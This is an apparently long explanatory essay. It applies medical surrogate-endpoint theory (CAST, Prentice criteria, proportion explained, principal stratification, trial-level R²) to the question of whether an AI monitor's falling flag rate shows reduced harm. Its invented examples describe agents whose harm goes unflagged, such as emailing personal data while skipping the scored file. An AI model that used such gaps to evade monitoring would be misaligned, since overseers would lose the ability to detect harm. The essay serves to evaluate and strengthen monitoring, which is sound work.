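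The drugs are probably more dangerous when heart muscle is short of blood. *The Clinical Safety and Efficacy of Sodium Channel Blocker Therapy* reports that the relative risk of death on the two drugs was 8.7 in patients with one type of heart attack (non-Q-wave), but 1.7 in the rest. This suggests that the drugs interact with poor blood supply more than with old scars. Another analysis of the CAST data found that 21% of patients in each group had a cardiac event within a year, but these events killed 55 people on the drugs and only 17 on placebo. On this account, the drugs made episodes fatal that patients would otherwise have survived. That would also explain why the heart recordings gave no warning, since they counted extra beats on an ordinary day and the danger arose during these episodes.

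Re-entry can't account for all 37 excess deaths, because 12 had other cardiac causes, mostly shock after a new heart attack. Flecainide also weakens the heart's contractions, which may have contributed.

### Moricizine and the other drugs

CAST also tested a third drug, moricizine, which showed no clear harm in 1989. The investigators continued with it alone in a second trial, CAST-II, which enrolled sicker patients, allowed a higher dose, and included a placebo group from the first dose (*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, 1992).

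The early placebo group mattered most because the original design would have put the first two weeks in the open-label phase and left any deaths in that period out of the comparison. In those two weeks, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who took a placebo or nothing. CAST-II stopped early, partly because of these deaths and partly because a long-term benefit had become very unlikely. Among patients who continued into the long-term phase, the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010) reports 49 deaths or cardiac arrests from arrhythmia on moricizine and 42 on placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain. The long-term results therefore show no benefit, and the evidence of harm comes from the first two weeks.

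A wider comparison suggests that the harm was not limited to the three drugs. *Effects of Prophylactic Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Acute Myocardial Infarction* (Teo, Yusuf and Furberg, 1993) pooled 138 randomised trials with 98,000 patients. Sodium-channel blockers as a class raised the odds of death by 14% (confidence interval 1% to 28%). Beta-blockers, which dampen the effect of adrenaline on the heart, lowered the odds by 19%. Maloney notes that this benefit was apparently unrelated to suppressing extra beats. A doctor who judged drugs by how well they suppressed extra beats could therefore have chosen ones that increased deaths and passed over beta-blockers.

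A trial can record deaths but leave them out of its main measurement. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* re-examines a small trial of lorcainide, another drug of this type. At six weeks, 2 of the 24 patients recorded on lorcainide had severe arrhythmias, compared with 13 of the 34 recorded on placebo. But 9 of the 48 patients who started lorcainide had died, compared with 1 of the 47 on placebo. The arrhythmia comparison left out these deaths because dead patients have no heart recordings. The original investigators called lorcainide an effective antiarrhythmic agent, but noted that they had not designed the trial to study survival.

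### The same inference for a monitor

A developer who relies on flags to judge a system change reasons in the same way.

| | Heartbeats | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | Patients with many extra beats die more often | Flagged runs end in harm more often |
| Observed | The drug reduces extra beats | The system change reduces flags |
| Inferred | The drug reduces deaths | The change reduces harm |
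| Needed | Deaths with and without the drug, compared at random | Final outcomes with and without the change, compared at random |

The inference can be false even when both observations are true, because the first compares patients (or runs) under the same conditions, while the second compares different conditions. Statisticians call it the surrogate paradox when a treatment improves a measurement associated with good outcomes but makes the outcomes worse.

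The drug trials also show two ways to misread an AI monitor's risk score. Suppose a developer adds a warning to an agent's prompt and the risk score drops on some tasks but not on others. If the tasks where it dropped end in fewer leaks, they may have been safer to begin with, like the CAST patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress. If the developer averages the scores at step ten, the average leaves out runs that had already ended in a leak at step six, just as the lorcainide recordings left out patients who had died.

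At least one AI monitor catches violations more reliably than extra heartbeats predicted deaths. The 26% of patients who had ten or more extra beats an hour were 2.6 times as likely to die within a year as the others. Flagging those patients would have caught 48% of the deaths (0.26 × 2.6 / (0.26 × 2.6 + 0.74)), whereas Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor caught about 95% of violations. But they measured that rate on existing systems, and it would fall if a new version did harm in a way the monitor doesn't score.

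Other well-supported surrogates have failed too. In a 1990 trial of women with osteoporosis, fluoride raised spinal bone density by about a third but did not significantly reduce spinal fractures, and fractures elsewhere roughly tripled. Torcetrapib raised "good" HDL cholesterol by 72% and lowered "bad" LDL by 25%, but its makers stopped a trial of some 15,000 patients in 2006 after more people died on the drug than without it.

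The inference sometimes holds, as when lowering blood pressure prevents strokes. A few famous failures don't show that it usually fails, and they aren't enough to estimate how often a reduction in flags would mislead.

### Disputes over the lesson

Philosophers of medicine disagree about what went wrong. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) sets out two readings. In one, Howick blames mechanistic reasoning, because doctors trusted an overly simple account of how extra beats lead to death, and only a randomised trial revealed the error. Howick doesn't reject such reasoning altogether, and *Exposing the Vanities-and a Qualified Defense-of Mechanistic Reasoning* argues for a middle ground.

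*Philosophers on drugs* (Holman, 2019) puts more weight on the drug industry's role. As Leefmann recounts it, many experts never accepted the case for suppressing extra beats. The cardiologist Bernard Lown, who had promoted the idea that extra beats trigger sudden death, warned that only a minority of patients needed treatment for them. The FDA and the companies then held a conference on whether to use suppression of extra beats as the endpoint for approving drugs. Its chair, Joel Morganroth, had company support and kept critics' objections from being properly discussed. The FDA accepted the endpoint, although several of its staff acknowledged that suppression did not guarantee a benefit. Companies later paid for seminars and published the same favourable studies several times. Holman concludes that the case gives no good reason to rank statistical evidence above mechanistic evidence.

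Leefmann assumes, without checking, that Holman's history is correct. Even if it is, Holman explains why so many people accepted the inference, while Howick explains why it was weak. Some of the weak evidence was also statistical rather than mechanistic. Bigger and colleagues' statistics were sound, but they came from observing patients and could not show what a drug would do.

A later trial supports Howick's caution about mechanisms. D-sotalol lengthens recovery time, which by the wavelength formula should prevent re-entry. But in a trial of patients much like those in CAST, 5.0% died on the drug, compared with 3.1% on placebo. Holman's account also applies to AI monitors, because a company that builds a system, chooses the monitor and decides which score counts as safe has the same interest in an easy endpoint as the drug companies had.

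Cardiologists now disagree about which patients the CAST result applies to. The investigators said in their *Preliminary report* (1989) that they did not know whether it applied to other patients. Guidelines nevertheless came to advise against flecainide for almost anyone with a structural heart abnormality. Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues (2026), in *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, accept that the drug was deadly in CAST but argue that doctors have applied the finding to people the trial never studied. Nearly four fifths of CAST patients had joined within 30 days of a heart attack, and more than a third had received no treatment to restore blood flow. Many of today's patients have stable disease, open arteries and hearts that pump normally.

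The newer evidence is mixed. In one matched comparison of patients with atrial fibrillation and stable coronary disease, 9.1% of those on flecainide died within three years, compared with 19.3% of those on another class of drugs. In a larger study, patients with obstructed arteries fared much worse on flecainide's class of drugs than on sotalol, with a hazard ratio of 3.80. In both studies, doctors chose each patient's drug. Since CAST, they have tended to keep flecainide for healthier patients, which could explain some or all of its apparent advantage in the first study. Karakasis and colleagues want prospective studies before anyone changes practice.

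## What do the Prentice criteria require, and could a monitor meet them?

In 1989, the year the CAST investigators stopped encainide and flecainide, the biostatistician Ross Prentice published *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, which set a strict condition for calling a measurement a surrogate. Other researchers used the word for any early measurement that correlated well enough with the true endpoint, but Prentice wanted to reserve it for measurements that support a conclusion about the treatment.

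Prentice defines a surrogate in terms of the *null hypothesis*, which states that the treatment in a trial makes no difference. A measurement is a surrogate if a test of the null hypothesis for the measurement is also a valid test of the null hypothesis for the true endpoint. A trial that finds an effect on the surrogate has then also found evidence of an effect on the true endpoint. The definition leaves out the size of the effect because a yes-or-no link is easier to apply.

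Whether a measurement qualifies as a surrogate depends on the treatments being compared. Prentice notes that blood pressure might be a surrogate for coronary heart disease in a trial of two blood-pressure drugs, but probably not in a trial of cholesterol drugs, which work through a different mechanism. Similarly, a monitor's score might be a surrogate when comparing two prompts but not when comparing two models.

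### The four criteria

Prentice derived conditions that researchers can check in the data from one trial, and later statisticians set them out as four criteria. *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments* (Buyse and Molenberghs, 1998) uses Z for the treatment, S for the surrogate and T for the true endpoint. The distribution of T is f(T) over all patients and f(T∣Z) within each treatment group. For a monitor, Z is the system version, S is whether the monitor flags a run, and T is whether the run ends in harm.

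| Criterion | In symbols | For a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| The treatment affects the surrogate | f(S∣Z) ≠ f(S) | The monitor flags one version's runs more often than the other's |
| The treatment affects the true endpoint | f(T∣Z) ≠ f(T) | One version's runs end in harm more often than the other's |
| The surrogate predicts the true endpoint | f(T∣S) ≠ f(T) | Flagged runs end in harm more often than unflagged runs |
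| The surrogate captures the whole effect | f(T∣S, Z) = f(T∣S) | A flagged run is equally likely to end in harm under either version, and so is an unflagged run |

The fourth criterion, *full capture*, is what allows anyone to infer harm from flags. Write S = 1 for a flag and T = 1 for harm. The harm rate of a version is then

P(T=1∣Z) = P(T=1∣S=1, Z) × P(S=1∣Z) + P(T=1∣S=0, Z) × P(S=0∣Z).

Under full capture, the two harm rates on the right are the same for every version, so harm can differ between versions only through the share of runs the monitor flags. The change in harm equals the change in that share multiplied by the difference in harm rate between flagged and unflagged runs. Since flagged runs have the higher harm rate, a version with a smaller flagged share must also have less harm.

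The CAST drugs did not meet this criterion. If patients with the same number of extra beats had faced the same risk on a drug as on placebo, suppressing the beats would have reduced deaths. Deaths rose instead, so at least some patients on a drug faced a higher risk than patients on placebo with the same number of extra beats.

### Fewer flags and more harm

The following numbers are invented. A developer adds a warning about personal data to an agent's prompt and assigns tasks at random to the old and new versions.

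| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that the monitor flags | 20% | 5% |
| Harm among flagged runs | 50% | 50% |
| Harm among unflagged runs | 2.5% | 12% |
| Harm among all runs | 12% | 13.9% |

The old version's harm rate is (0.20 × 0.50) + (0.80 × 0.025) = 0.12, and the new version's is (0.05 × 0.50) + (0.95 × 0.12) = 0.139. Harm has risen even though flags have fallen by three quarters. Under full capture, the harm rate among unflagged runs would have stayed at 2.5%, and the new version's overall harm rate would have been (0.05 × 0.50) + (0.95 × 0.025), or about 4.9%. A developer who knew only the old version's harm rates and the new version's flag rate would have predicted 4.9%.

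The first three criteria hold here. Full capture holds for flagged runs but fails for unflagged ones. This could easily happen if the agent skips the working file that the monitor scores but keeps emailing personal data. If the prompt hid 15% of runs from the monitor without changing their outcomes, the harm rate would be 10% among unflagged runs and would stay at 12% overall. Only a little more harm would then produce the paradox.

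Within each version, the monitor still separates dangerous runs from safer ones. In the new version, a flagged run is about four times as likely to end in harm as an unflagged one, and half of all flags are correct, as before. But the monitor now flags only 18% of harmful runs, down from 83%. A team that reviewed only flagged runs would miss this drop, because detecting it requires knowing how some unflagged runs ended.

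That check can take fairly few runs. The developer would need about 5,000 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 12% and 13.9%, but only about 130 unflagged runs of each to have the same chance of detecting the difference between 2.5% and 12%.

### Could a monitor meet them?

A developer can easily show that a change affects flags, since the monitor scores every run. The monitors in published tests also predict harm on existing systems. To show that the change affects harm, the developer needs final outcomes under both versions and a change that does alter harm. Molenberghs, Buyse and colleagues (2002) point out in *Statistical challenges in the evaluation of surrogate endpoints in randomized trials* that this last requirement excludes trials in which the treatment had no significant effect, even when the surrogate and true endpoint agree. Similarly,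 a prompt change that altered neither flags nor harm could not help validate the monitor under these criteria.

Full capture is much harder to meet, because a treatment can affect the true endpoint in ways the surrogate doesn't reflect. Prentice discusses tumour shrinkage as a surrogate for survival in cancer trials. It fails if one drug is more toxic than another, because toxicity can kill patients without enlarging the tumour. Similarly, a monitor fails if something changes the harm rate without changing the score. For example, a new prompt might affect only how the agent writes its final email, which happens after the prefix has ended, so the score can't reflect the change.

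Choosing the alarm threshold is also difficult, for a reason Prentice describes in breast cancer screening. Suppose researchers compare screening programmes using a diagnosis of advanced cancer as a surrogate for death. They must define "advanced" broadly enough that women without the diagnosis have almost no risk of dying from the disease, but narrowly enough that women with it face the same risk whether or not they attended screening. A low alarm threshold leaves few dangerous runs unflagged, but the flagged runs range from mildly suspicious to nearly certain harm, and a new version could change that mixture. With a high threshold, the flagged runs are more alike, but more of the dangerous ones go unflagged.

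Prentice's own remedy is to define full capture using the surrogate's whole history up to each moment, so a monitor's scores at every step are a better candidate than a single flag. Judging later also helps, because a monitor that reads the whole run can come close to full capture by recognising the harm, but by then it no longer gives an early warning.

Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about whether many measurements would qualify. He cited the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial. The intervention group had lower blood pressure and cholesterol and smoked less than the control group, but the expected difference in deaths from coronary heart disease did not appear. Medical researchers have largely come to share his doubts. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for trial designers, describes the criteria as conceptually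 important but of limited use in practice.

### The proportion explained

Full capture means that a difference is zero, which is hard to establish in practice. A trial may find no significant difference only because it was too small.

Buyse and Molenberghs illustrate the problem with a trial of interferon-α in 190 patients with age-related macular degeneration, which gradually destroys sight. The true endpoint was losing at least three lines of vision on an eye chart within a year, and the candidate surrogate was losing at least two lines within six months. Interferon made things worse, with 54% of patients who took it losing at least three lines, compared with 38% on placebo. Early loss was also more common on interferon and strongly predicted later loss, so the first three criteria held.

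After adjustment for early loss, interferon still multiplied the odds of later loss by 1.44, but this remaining effect was not statistically significant, so the criteria had apparently been met. However, a rough 95% confidence interval calculated from the published figures runs from 0.7 to 3.0. Interferon could therefore have done all its damage through early loss, or it could have tripled the odds of later loss by some other route.

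Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, proposed estimating how much of the effect the surrogate accounts for. If β is the treatment's effect on the true endpoint and β_S is what remains after adjustment for the surrogate, the *proportion explained* is

PE = 1 − β_S/β.

PE is 1 if the surrogate captures the full treatment effect and 0 if it captures none of it. Freedman and colleagues suggest accepting a surrogate only if the lower confidence limit for PE exceeds a chosen value such as 0.5 or 0.75.

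Their example is a trial of the cholesterol-lowering drug cholestyramine in 3,806 men. About 8.8% of the men on placebo and 6.9% of those on the drug had a heart attack or died of coronary disease. Adjusting for cholesterol halved the drug's estimated effect, from −0.261 to −0.131 on a logarithmic scale, so PE was 0.50, with a confidence interval from 0.07 to 5.91. In the macular degeneration trial, PE was 0.45, with an interval from −0.30 to 4.35. With ten times as many patients and the same results, that interval would still have run from 0.22 to 0.75.

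The intervals are so wide because PE divides by the treatment's effect on the true endpoint, which may be close to zero and which a trial usually measures poorly. Freedman and colleagues calculate that this effect should be at least four times its standard error (the typical size of its sampling error). Even then, a surrogate that truly explained the whole effect would have at best a 25% chance of passing the 0.75 test. If a change to an AI system halved the rate of harm from 2% to 1%, an effect of four standard errors would take roughly 5,000 runs of each version, with the final outcome measured in every run. Buyse and Molenberghs observe that anyone who could measure a treatment's effect on the true endpoint that precisely wouldn't need a surrogate. A developer might still find it worthwhile to do all these runs and measurements if the result carried over to later changes, but the criteria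 alone don't guarantee that it would.

Some problems with PE would remain even with more data. Despite its name, it isn't a proportion, and it can fall below 0 or rise above 1. In the invented example, the fall in flags by itself would have lowered harm by 7.1 percentage points, but harm actually rose by 1.9, which gives a PE of −3.75. The formula of Freedman and colleagues also assumes that any remaining effect is the same at every level of the surrogate, which is false in this example. PE also depends on the scale used. Interferon's PE of 0.45 is calculated from log odds. Working in percentage points and applying the placebo group's risks to the interferon group gives 0.69 for the same patients.

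Molenberghs and colleagues construct an even odder case, in which the treatment shifts the surrogate and the true endpoint by the same amount. A patient's treatment and surrogate value together predict the true endpoint exactly, yet PE can take any positive value, depending on how much the surrogate varies among patients. Buyse and Molenberghs therefore prefer two separate measures, one of how well the surrogate predicts the true endpoint in individual patients and one of how the treatment's effect on the surrogate compares with its effect on the true endpoint. The second becomes useful only with data from many trials.

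### Hidden common causes

Random assignment makes the old and new versions' tasks comparable as whole groups, but it doesn't make their unflagged runs comparable, because the version influences which runs the monitor flags. Anything that affects both flags and harm can then distort a comparison of the unflagged runs.

Suppose, in another invented example, that half of all tasks involve sensitive data. Under either version, sensitive tasks end in harm 30% of the time and routine tasks 2% of the time. The monitor flags 60% of the old version's sensitive runs and 10% of its routine ones, but only 20% of the new version's sensitive runs and none of its routine ones. Harm among unflagged runs then rises from 10.6% to 14.4% because more of them are sensitive, although the new version hasn't changed how any run ends. The failure of full capture correctly shows that flags are misleading about this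 change, but it would be wrong to conclude that the new version makes unflagged tasks more dangerous.

The opposite mistake, wrongly concluding that the score captures the full effect, would be worse. It could happen if a shift in which tasks go unflagged cancelled out a harmful effect that bypasses the score. The two might not cancel after the next system change. Developers can record the type of task and compare tasks of the same type, but they can't adjust for causes they haven't thought of. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* makes the general objection that comparing patients who happen to have the same surrogate value is not equivalent to fixing that value by experiment.

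### How the paradox survives the criteria

When the surrogate is a yes-or-no flag, the formula for harm rates rules out one form of the surrogate paradox. If full capture holds and flagged runs are more dangerous, harm can't rise when flags fall. With three or more levels of risk, this is no longer guaranteed. Buyse and Molenberghs give an artificial dataset in which the true endpoint occurs in 20%, 50% and 80% of patients at successive levels of the surrogate, on either treatment. The new treatment moves patients out of the middle level, some up and some down. The surrogate's distribution changes greatly, yet 56% of patients in each group reach the true endpoint.

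With a small change to this example, the average risk level can fall while harm rises, even though all four criteria hold. Suppose runs at risk levels 1, 2 and 3 end in harm 1%, 2% and 40% of the time under both versions. The old version has 10% of its runs at level 1, 80% at level 2 and 10% at level 3, and the new version has 45%, 40% and 15%. The average risk level falls from 2.0 to 1.7, but harm rises from 5.7% to about 7.3%. The average misleads because it gives both steps between levels equal weight, although the step from 1 to 2 adds 1 percentage point of harm and the step from 2 to 3 adds 38. A developer can avoid this by replacing each level with its measured harm rate before averaging. Under full capture, that average equals the version's harm rate.

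*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) describes a causal form of the paradox, in which the treatment improves the surrogate on average and improving the surrogate benefits patients on average, yet the treatment harms patients on average. This can occur even if the treatment works only through the surrogate. Suppose that suppressing extra heartbeats would lower the risk of death by five percentage points in 70% of patients and raise it by five points in the other 30%. Suppressing them in everyone would lower the overall death rate by two points. But if a drug suppresses them in only 20% of the first group and 90% of the second, the death rate rises by 0.65 points. This happens because a hidden difference between the groups affects both who responds to the drug and whether the response helps them.

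Averages can also conceal harm to individuals. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (Ma, Yin and colleagues, 2017) constructs a population in which the surrogate fully captures the treatment's effect on the outcome, and the treatment raises the share of good outcomes by three percentage points. The treatment doesn't worsen anyone's surrogate, and a better surrogate doesn't worsen anyone's outcome. Yet 23.5% of people have a bad outcome with the treatment and would have had a good one without it. The paper's real-world example is warfarin, which prevents strokes but causes fatal bleeding in some patients. Similarly, an AI agent that is safer on average could be more dangerous for one customer's tasks.

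### Comparing the same patient under both treatments

In 2002, Frangakis and Rubin proposed a definition of a surrogate that avoids comparing groups whose membership the treatment has affected. Each patient has two possible surrogate values, one under each treatment, though only one occurs. *Principal stratification* groups patients by this pair of values. Since the pair doesn't depend on which treatment the patient gets, it works like a characteristic the patient had before the trial, so random assignment still makes the comparison of treatments within each group fair.

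*Informed decision‐making* (Weir and Taylor, 2022) describes two requirements that Frangakis and Rubin set for a surrogate. The first, *causal necessity*, is that the treatment can affect the true endpoint only where it has affected the surrogate. The second is that the surrogate must predict the true endpoint well in a later study that measures only the surrogate. A surrogate is a *principal surrogate* if patients whose surrogate value would be the same under both treatments have, as a group, the same outcomes under both.

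The hypothetical prompt change shows what these groups add. Suppose that each task has a fixed result under each version and that no task is flagged only under the new version. Suppose also that the tasks that lose their flag were as dangerous under the old version as the tasks that keep it. At least two explanations then fit everything the developer observed.

| Versions under which the monitor flags the task | Share of tasks | Harm, old version | Harm, new version: first account | Harm, new version: second account |
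|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 5% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Old only | 15% | 50% | 63% | 0% |
| Neither | 80% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 14% |

In the first account, the prompt made dangerous tasks slightly worse and stopped the monitor from flagging them, so the developer needs a better monitor. In the second, the prompt fixed every task that lost its flag but made previously safe tasks dangerous, so the developer needs a better prompt. Under both accounts, the new version's harm rate is about 12% among unflagged runs and about 14% overall. The first account also satisfies causal necessity, since harm changes only where the flag changes. A principal surrogate can therefore indicate the wrong direction of effect, and Ma and colleagues cite earlier work with a similar conclusion.

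No ordinary trial can tell the two accounts apart, because nobody can treat the same patient with and without the drug over the same period. Wolfson and Henn (2014), in *Hard, harder, hardest*, show that without further assumptions, even an infinitely large trial would not reveal the risks within each group. They describe assumptions that would help:

- Everyone's surrogate is measurable at the chosen time. This fails in an HIV vaccine trial if someone becomes infected before researchers measure the immune response, and for a monitor if a run ends before the prefix does.
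- Everyone on placebo has the same surrogate value, as when the surrogate is the level of a substance that the body makes only from the drug. Few monitor scores are like this, since runs of the old version already differ.
- The treatment moves the surrogate in one direction only. The table above assumes this for flags, and two accounts still fit.

When such assumptions are implausible, Wolfson and Henn recommend laboratory experiments and studies of mechanism instead.

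### How far replay removes the obstacle

*Replay* means restarting an AI system many times from the same prefix. If the prefix is empty, the system starts the task afresh, so a developer can give the same task to both versions. A doctor cannot start the same patient afresh on each treatment. In the invented example, the developer could replay the tasks that the monitor flags under neither version. The first account would be right if their harm rate stayed near 2.5%, and the second if it rose to about 14%.

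Randomness complicates this because language models usually choose each token partly by chance, so the monitor may flag one attempt at a task and not the next. Each task then has a probability of being flagged under each version instead of a fixed pair of results, and the developer has to sort tasks by these probabilities. The developer can't observe how a particular run of the old version would have gone under the new one. Using the same random numbers for both versions doesn't solve this, because the versions assign different probabilities to each token, and how the runs pair up would depend on how the random numbers are matched to tokens.

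For most decisions about a system change, probabilities for each task are enough. Replaying the same tasks under both versions also removes a large source of hidden common causes, because the properties of the task itself are the same in both. Chance events during the run can still affect both the flag and the ending. Estimates from a small number of attempts are also imprecise. If 3 of 20 attempts at a task end in harm, the 95% confidence interval for its harm rate runs from about 3% to 38%, so the developer has to pool many tasks or run many more attempts.

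Replaying runs from the middle tests full capture more directly. For example, the old and new versions of the customer-feedback agent could each continue many times from the same first three steps. A monitor that reads only those steps must give both versions the same score. If the new version then emails raw records more often, no such monitor can detect the difference, however well its designers train it. They would have to score the run at a later step or include the agent's version in the monitor's input.

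A finding of no difference is weaker evidence, because the new version might never have written that prefix. Suppose the new prompt leads the agent to avoid saving personal data. Restarted from a prefix in which it has apparently just done so, the agent might stop and delete the file, or it might treat the earlier step as a sign that someone had approved it. Either way, the measured harm rate describes a situation that seldom arises in use. (Chan and colleagues met a milder form of this problem when they made models answer after reasoning that they had cut short.)

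A developer can reduce the problem by taking prefixes from both versions and reporting the results for each set separately. A developer with access to the model's token probabilities can also check how likely each version was to write the other's prefixes, and set aside the unlikely ones. If few are left, the two versions behave too differently for this test, and the developer can compare only whole tasks.

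Replay also requires restoring the surroundings. A developer can return a simulated workplace's database and inbox to their state at step three, but not a live customer's memory of the conversation, and replay in a simulator measures only the harms that the simulator includes. Even a clean result applies only to the two versions compared. To rely on flags for the next change without replaying it, the developer would need to know how flags and harm had varied together over many earlier changes.

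## Why can a monitor predict single runs well and still misjudge a system change?

A history of many system changes can show whether the ones that lowered a monitor's score also lowered harm. For the equivalent question in medicine, Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, proposed a measure of how well a treatment's effect on a surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. They also proposed a separate measure of how well the surrogate predicts the outcome in single patients, and a surrogate can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

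### One point per patient, one point per trial

In their model, each trial compares a new treatment (Z = 1) with an old one (Z = 0). A patient in trial i has a surrogate value S and a true endpoint T:

S = m_i + α_i Z + e_S

T = n_i + β_i Z + e_T

Here m_i and n_i are the averages of the surrogate and the true endpoint on the old treatment, and α_i and β_i are the new treatment's effects on those two measures. The last terms, e_S and e_T, are this patient's differences from the averages for the same trial and treatment.

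*Individual-level surrogacy* concerns e_S and e_T. Researchers plot one against the other, with one point per patient, and calculate

R²(individual) = cov(e_S, e_T)² / [var(e_S) × var(e_T)],

where var is the variance of a quantity and cov is the covariance of two quantities, which measures how far they vary together. The result is the squared correlation between the two endpoints after adjustment for trial and treatment. For a monitor, a high value means that runs which score high for their version also tend to end badly for their version.

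*Trial-level surrogacy* concerns α_i and β_i. This plot has one point per trial, with the effect on the surrogate on the horizontal axis and the effect on the true endpoint on the vertical axis:

R²(trial) = cov(α, β)² / [var(α) × var(β)].

(A fuller version also uses m_i to predict β_i.) Suppose four system changes altered a monitor's flag rate by −10, −5, 0 and +5 percentage points, and the harm rate by −4, −1, −1 and +2 points. The formula gives an R² of 0.9, so the changes in flag rate account for most of the variation in the changes in harm rate. The formula gives equal weight to the system change that left the flag rate the same, which the Prentice criteria would have ruled out.

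Buyse and colleagues tried both measures on two diseases. In advanced ovarian cancer, they tested the time until the disease progressed as a surrogate for survival time. The R² was 0.94 at the trial level and 0.89 at the individual level, and they accepted the surrogate, although it would save little time because most patients die within a year of progression. In the trial of interferon for macular degeneration, they tested sight at six months as a surrogate for sight at one year. The R² was 0.69 at the trial level and 0.48 at the individual level, and they rejected it. The proportion explained had been too imprecise in that trial to support any verdict.

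The ovarian data came from only four trials and the eye data from one, so most of the points on the "trial" plots are single hospitals, some with only two patients. Every hospital within a trial compared the same two treatments, so the eye plot in particular can't show how a third treatment would behave. Small hospitals also give noisy estimates of the treatment's effects on the two endpoints. Both estimates come from the same patients, so when the endpoints are correlated across patients, the noise is correlated too, and this can raise the trial-level R² by itself. A model that separates this noise from real differences between hospitals still gave an R² of 0.95 for ovarian cancer, but with a standard error almost six times as large. A developer who split one experiment on a new prompt into small batches of tasks would have the same two problems, a single comparison and correlated noise.

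A single trial that isn't split gives only one point, so researchers can calculate only the ratio β/α, which was 0.65 in the two larger ovarian trials, and must assume that it will hold for the next treatment. A few trials may not be enough either. In simulations of small trials that differed little from one another, the fitting procedure found a solution in 98% of attempts with 50 trials but only 44% with ten.

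### Two surrogates in breast cancer

*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) compares two surrogates from the same disease. The first is *complete response*, which means that pathologists find no cancer left in the tissue a surgeon removes after the patient has taken drugs to shrink the tumour. The second is *disease-free survival*, the time after surgery until the cancer returns or the patient dies. The trials used to assess disease-free survival tested drugs for HER2-positive cancer, whose cells carry too much of a growth-promoting protein.

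| | Complete response | Disease-free survival |
|---|---|---|
| Stands in for | Event-free survival (time to progression, recurrence or death) | Overall survival |
| Data | 12 trials, 11,955 patients | 8 trials, 21,480 patients |
| Link between patients | Hazard ratio 0.44 (0.39 to 0.51) | Correlation 0.90 (0.89 to 0.90) |
| Trial-level R² | 0.03 (0 to 0.25) | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.00) |

Patients with a complete response later had events at less than half the rate of other patients, so a doctor who knows that a patient's tumour has gone can reasonably be more hopeful. But trials in which a new treatment produced many more complete responses did not reliably have larger gains in event-free survival.

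The result caused a long argument. Critics pointed out that the analysis covered only 12 trials, mixed molecular subtypes of the disease, and compared very different treatments. Some concluded that complete response should count as a surrogate simply because patients who achieve it tend to do better. Buyse, Saad and colleagues reply that this claim is unfounded however flawed the analysis was, because weak evidence across trials doesn't turn a link among patients into evidence that a treatment that raises the response rate will also improve long-term outcomes. The FDA accepts complete response for accelerated approval, as reasonably likely to predict long-term benefit, but requires evidence of the benefit itself before it grants full approval.

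Disease-free survival had some advantages in this analysis because it counts deaths as well as recurrences, so it partly overlaps with overall survival, and because the trials all tested similar drugs. The analysis also left out one outlying trial. The surrogate is still valuable, because it takes six years for about 20% of these patients to have a recurrence or die, and 13 years for 20% to die. An equivalent AI monitor would read each run until harm had begun, and would be tested on only one kind of system change.

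### Why neither level guarantees the other

Proposition 1 of Schultzberg's paper proves that neither kind of evidence implies the other. Full capture can hold in every comparison even though effects on the surrogate don't predict the direction of effects on the outcome. It can also fail in every comparison when effects on the surrogate and the outcome match exactly. The proof constructs an example of each case, and both examples have simple versions for flags.

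Imagine a company that runs two agents under one monitor, which flags any run that opens customer records. The support agent tends to open records when it is about to share too much, so its flagged runs are the dangerous ones. The billing agent opens them to check a customer's identity before it acts, so its flagged runs are the cautious ones. The company changes each agent, and both changes cut flags from 50% of runs to 30%. Now suppose a round of training makes a third agent more careful in general, so that it opens fewer records early in a run and sends out less personal data at the end. Within each version of this agent, runs that open records early are no more or less likely to end with personal data being sent out.

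| Change | Flagged runs | Harm if flagged | Harm if not flagged | Harm overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the support agent | 50% → 30% | 40% → 40% | 10% → 10% | 25% → 19% |
| To the billing agent | 50% → 30% | 10% → 10% | 40% → 40% | 25% → 31% |
| Training for care | 20% → 10% | 20% → 10% | 20% → 10% | 20% → 10% |

For the support and billing agents, flags predict the outcome of single runs and capture the whole effect of each change. Yet the same 20-point fall in flags goes with less harm for one agent and more for the other. A developer who knew which agent had changed could work out whether harm rose or fell. In Schultzberg's construction the developer can't do this, because the direction varies at random from one change to the next.

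In the training example, the reverse is true. Flagged runs are no more dangerous than unflagged ones, so using the flags to pick runs for review is no better than picking at random. But the flag rate and the harm rate both fall by ten points, and if other rounds of training followed the same pattern, the flag rate would be an excellent measure of whether training had worked.

Schultzberg's first case concerns Prentice's criteria within each comparison, not the R²(individual) of Buyse and colleagues, which pools all the trials. If both agents supplied equal numbers of runs, the positive link in one would cancel the negative link in the other, and the pooled figure would be zero. A surrogate can also predict individual outcomes well and treatment effects poorly when the link between patients has the same direction in every trial, as complete tumour response shows.

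A little algebra shows how. Let g be the gap in harm rate between flagged and unflagged runs, and assume that it is the same in every version. Let d_i be the amount by which change i alters the harm rate among runs with the same flag status. Then the change's effect on harm is

β_i = g α_i + d_i.

Tests on single runs measure g. They contain no information about d_i, which exists only when somebody changes the system. If d_i is unrelated to α_i, then

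R²(trial) = g² var(α) / [g² var(α) + var(d)].

If the gap is 40 percentage points and the changes' effects on the flag rate have a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 5 points, the part of the harm effect that goes with flags has a standard deviation of 2 points. R² is then 0.5 if d also has a standard deviation of 2 points, but 0.1 if d has a standard deviation of 6 points. The monitor could be equally accurate on single runs in both cases. Under the same formula, trial-level R² may also be low because the changes tested differed too little in their effect on flags.

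### Even perfect correlation is not enough

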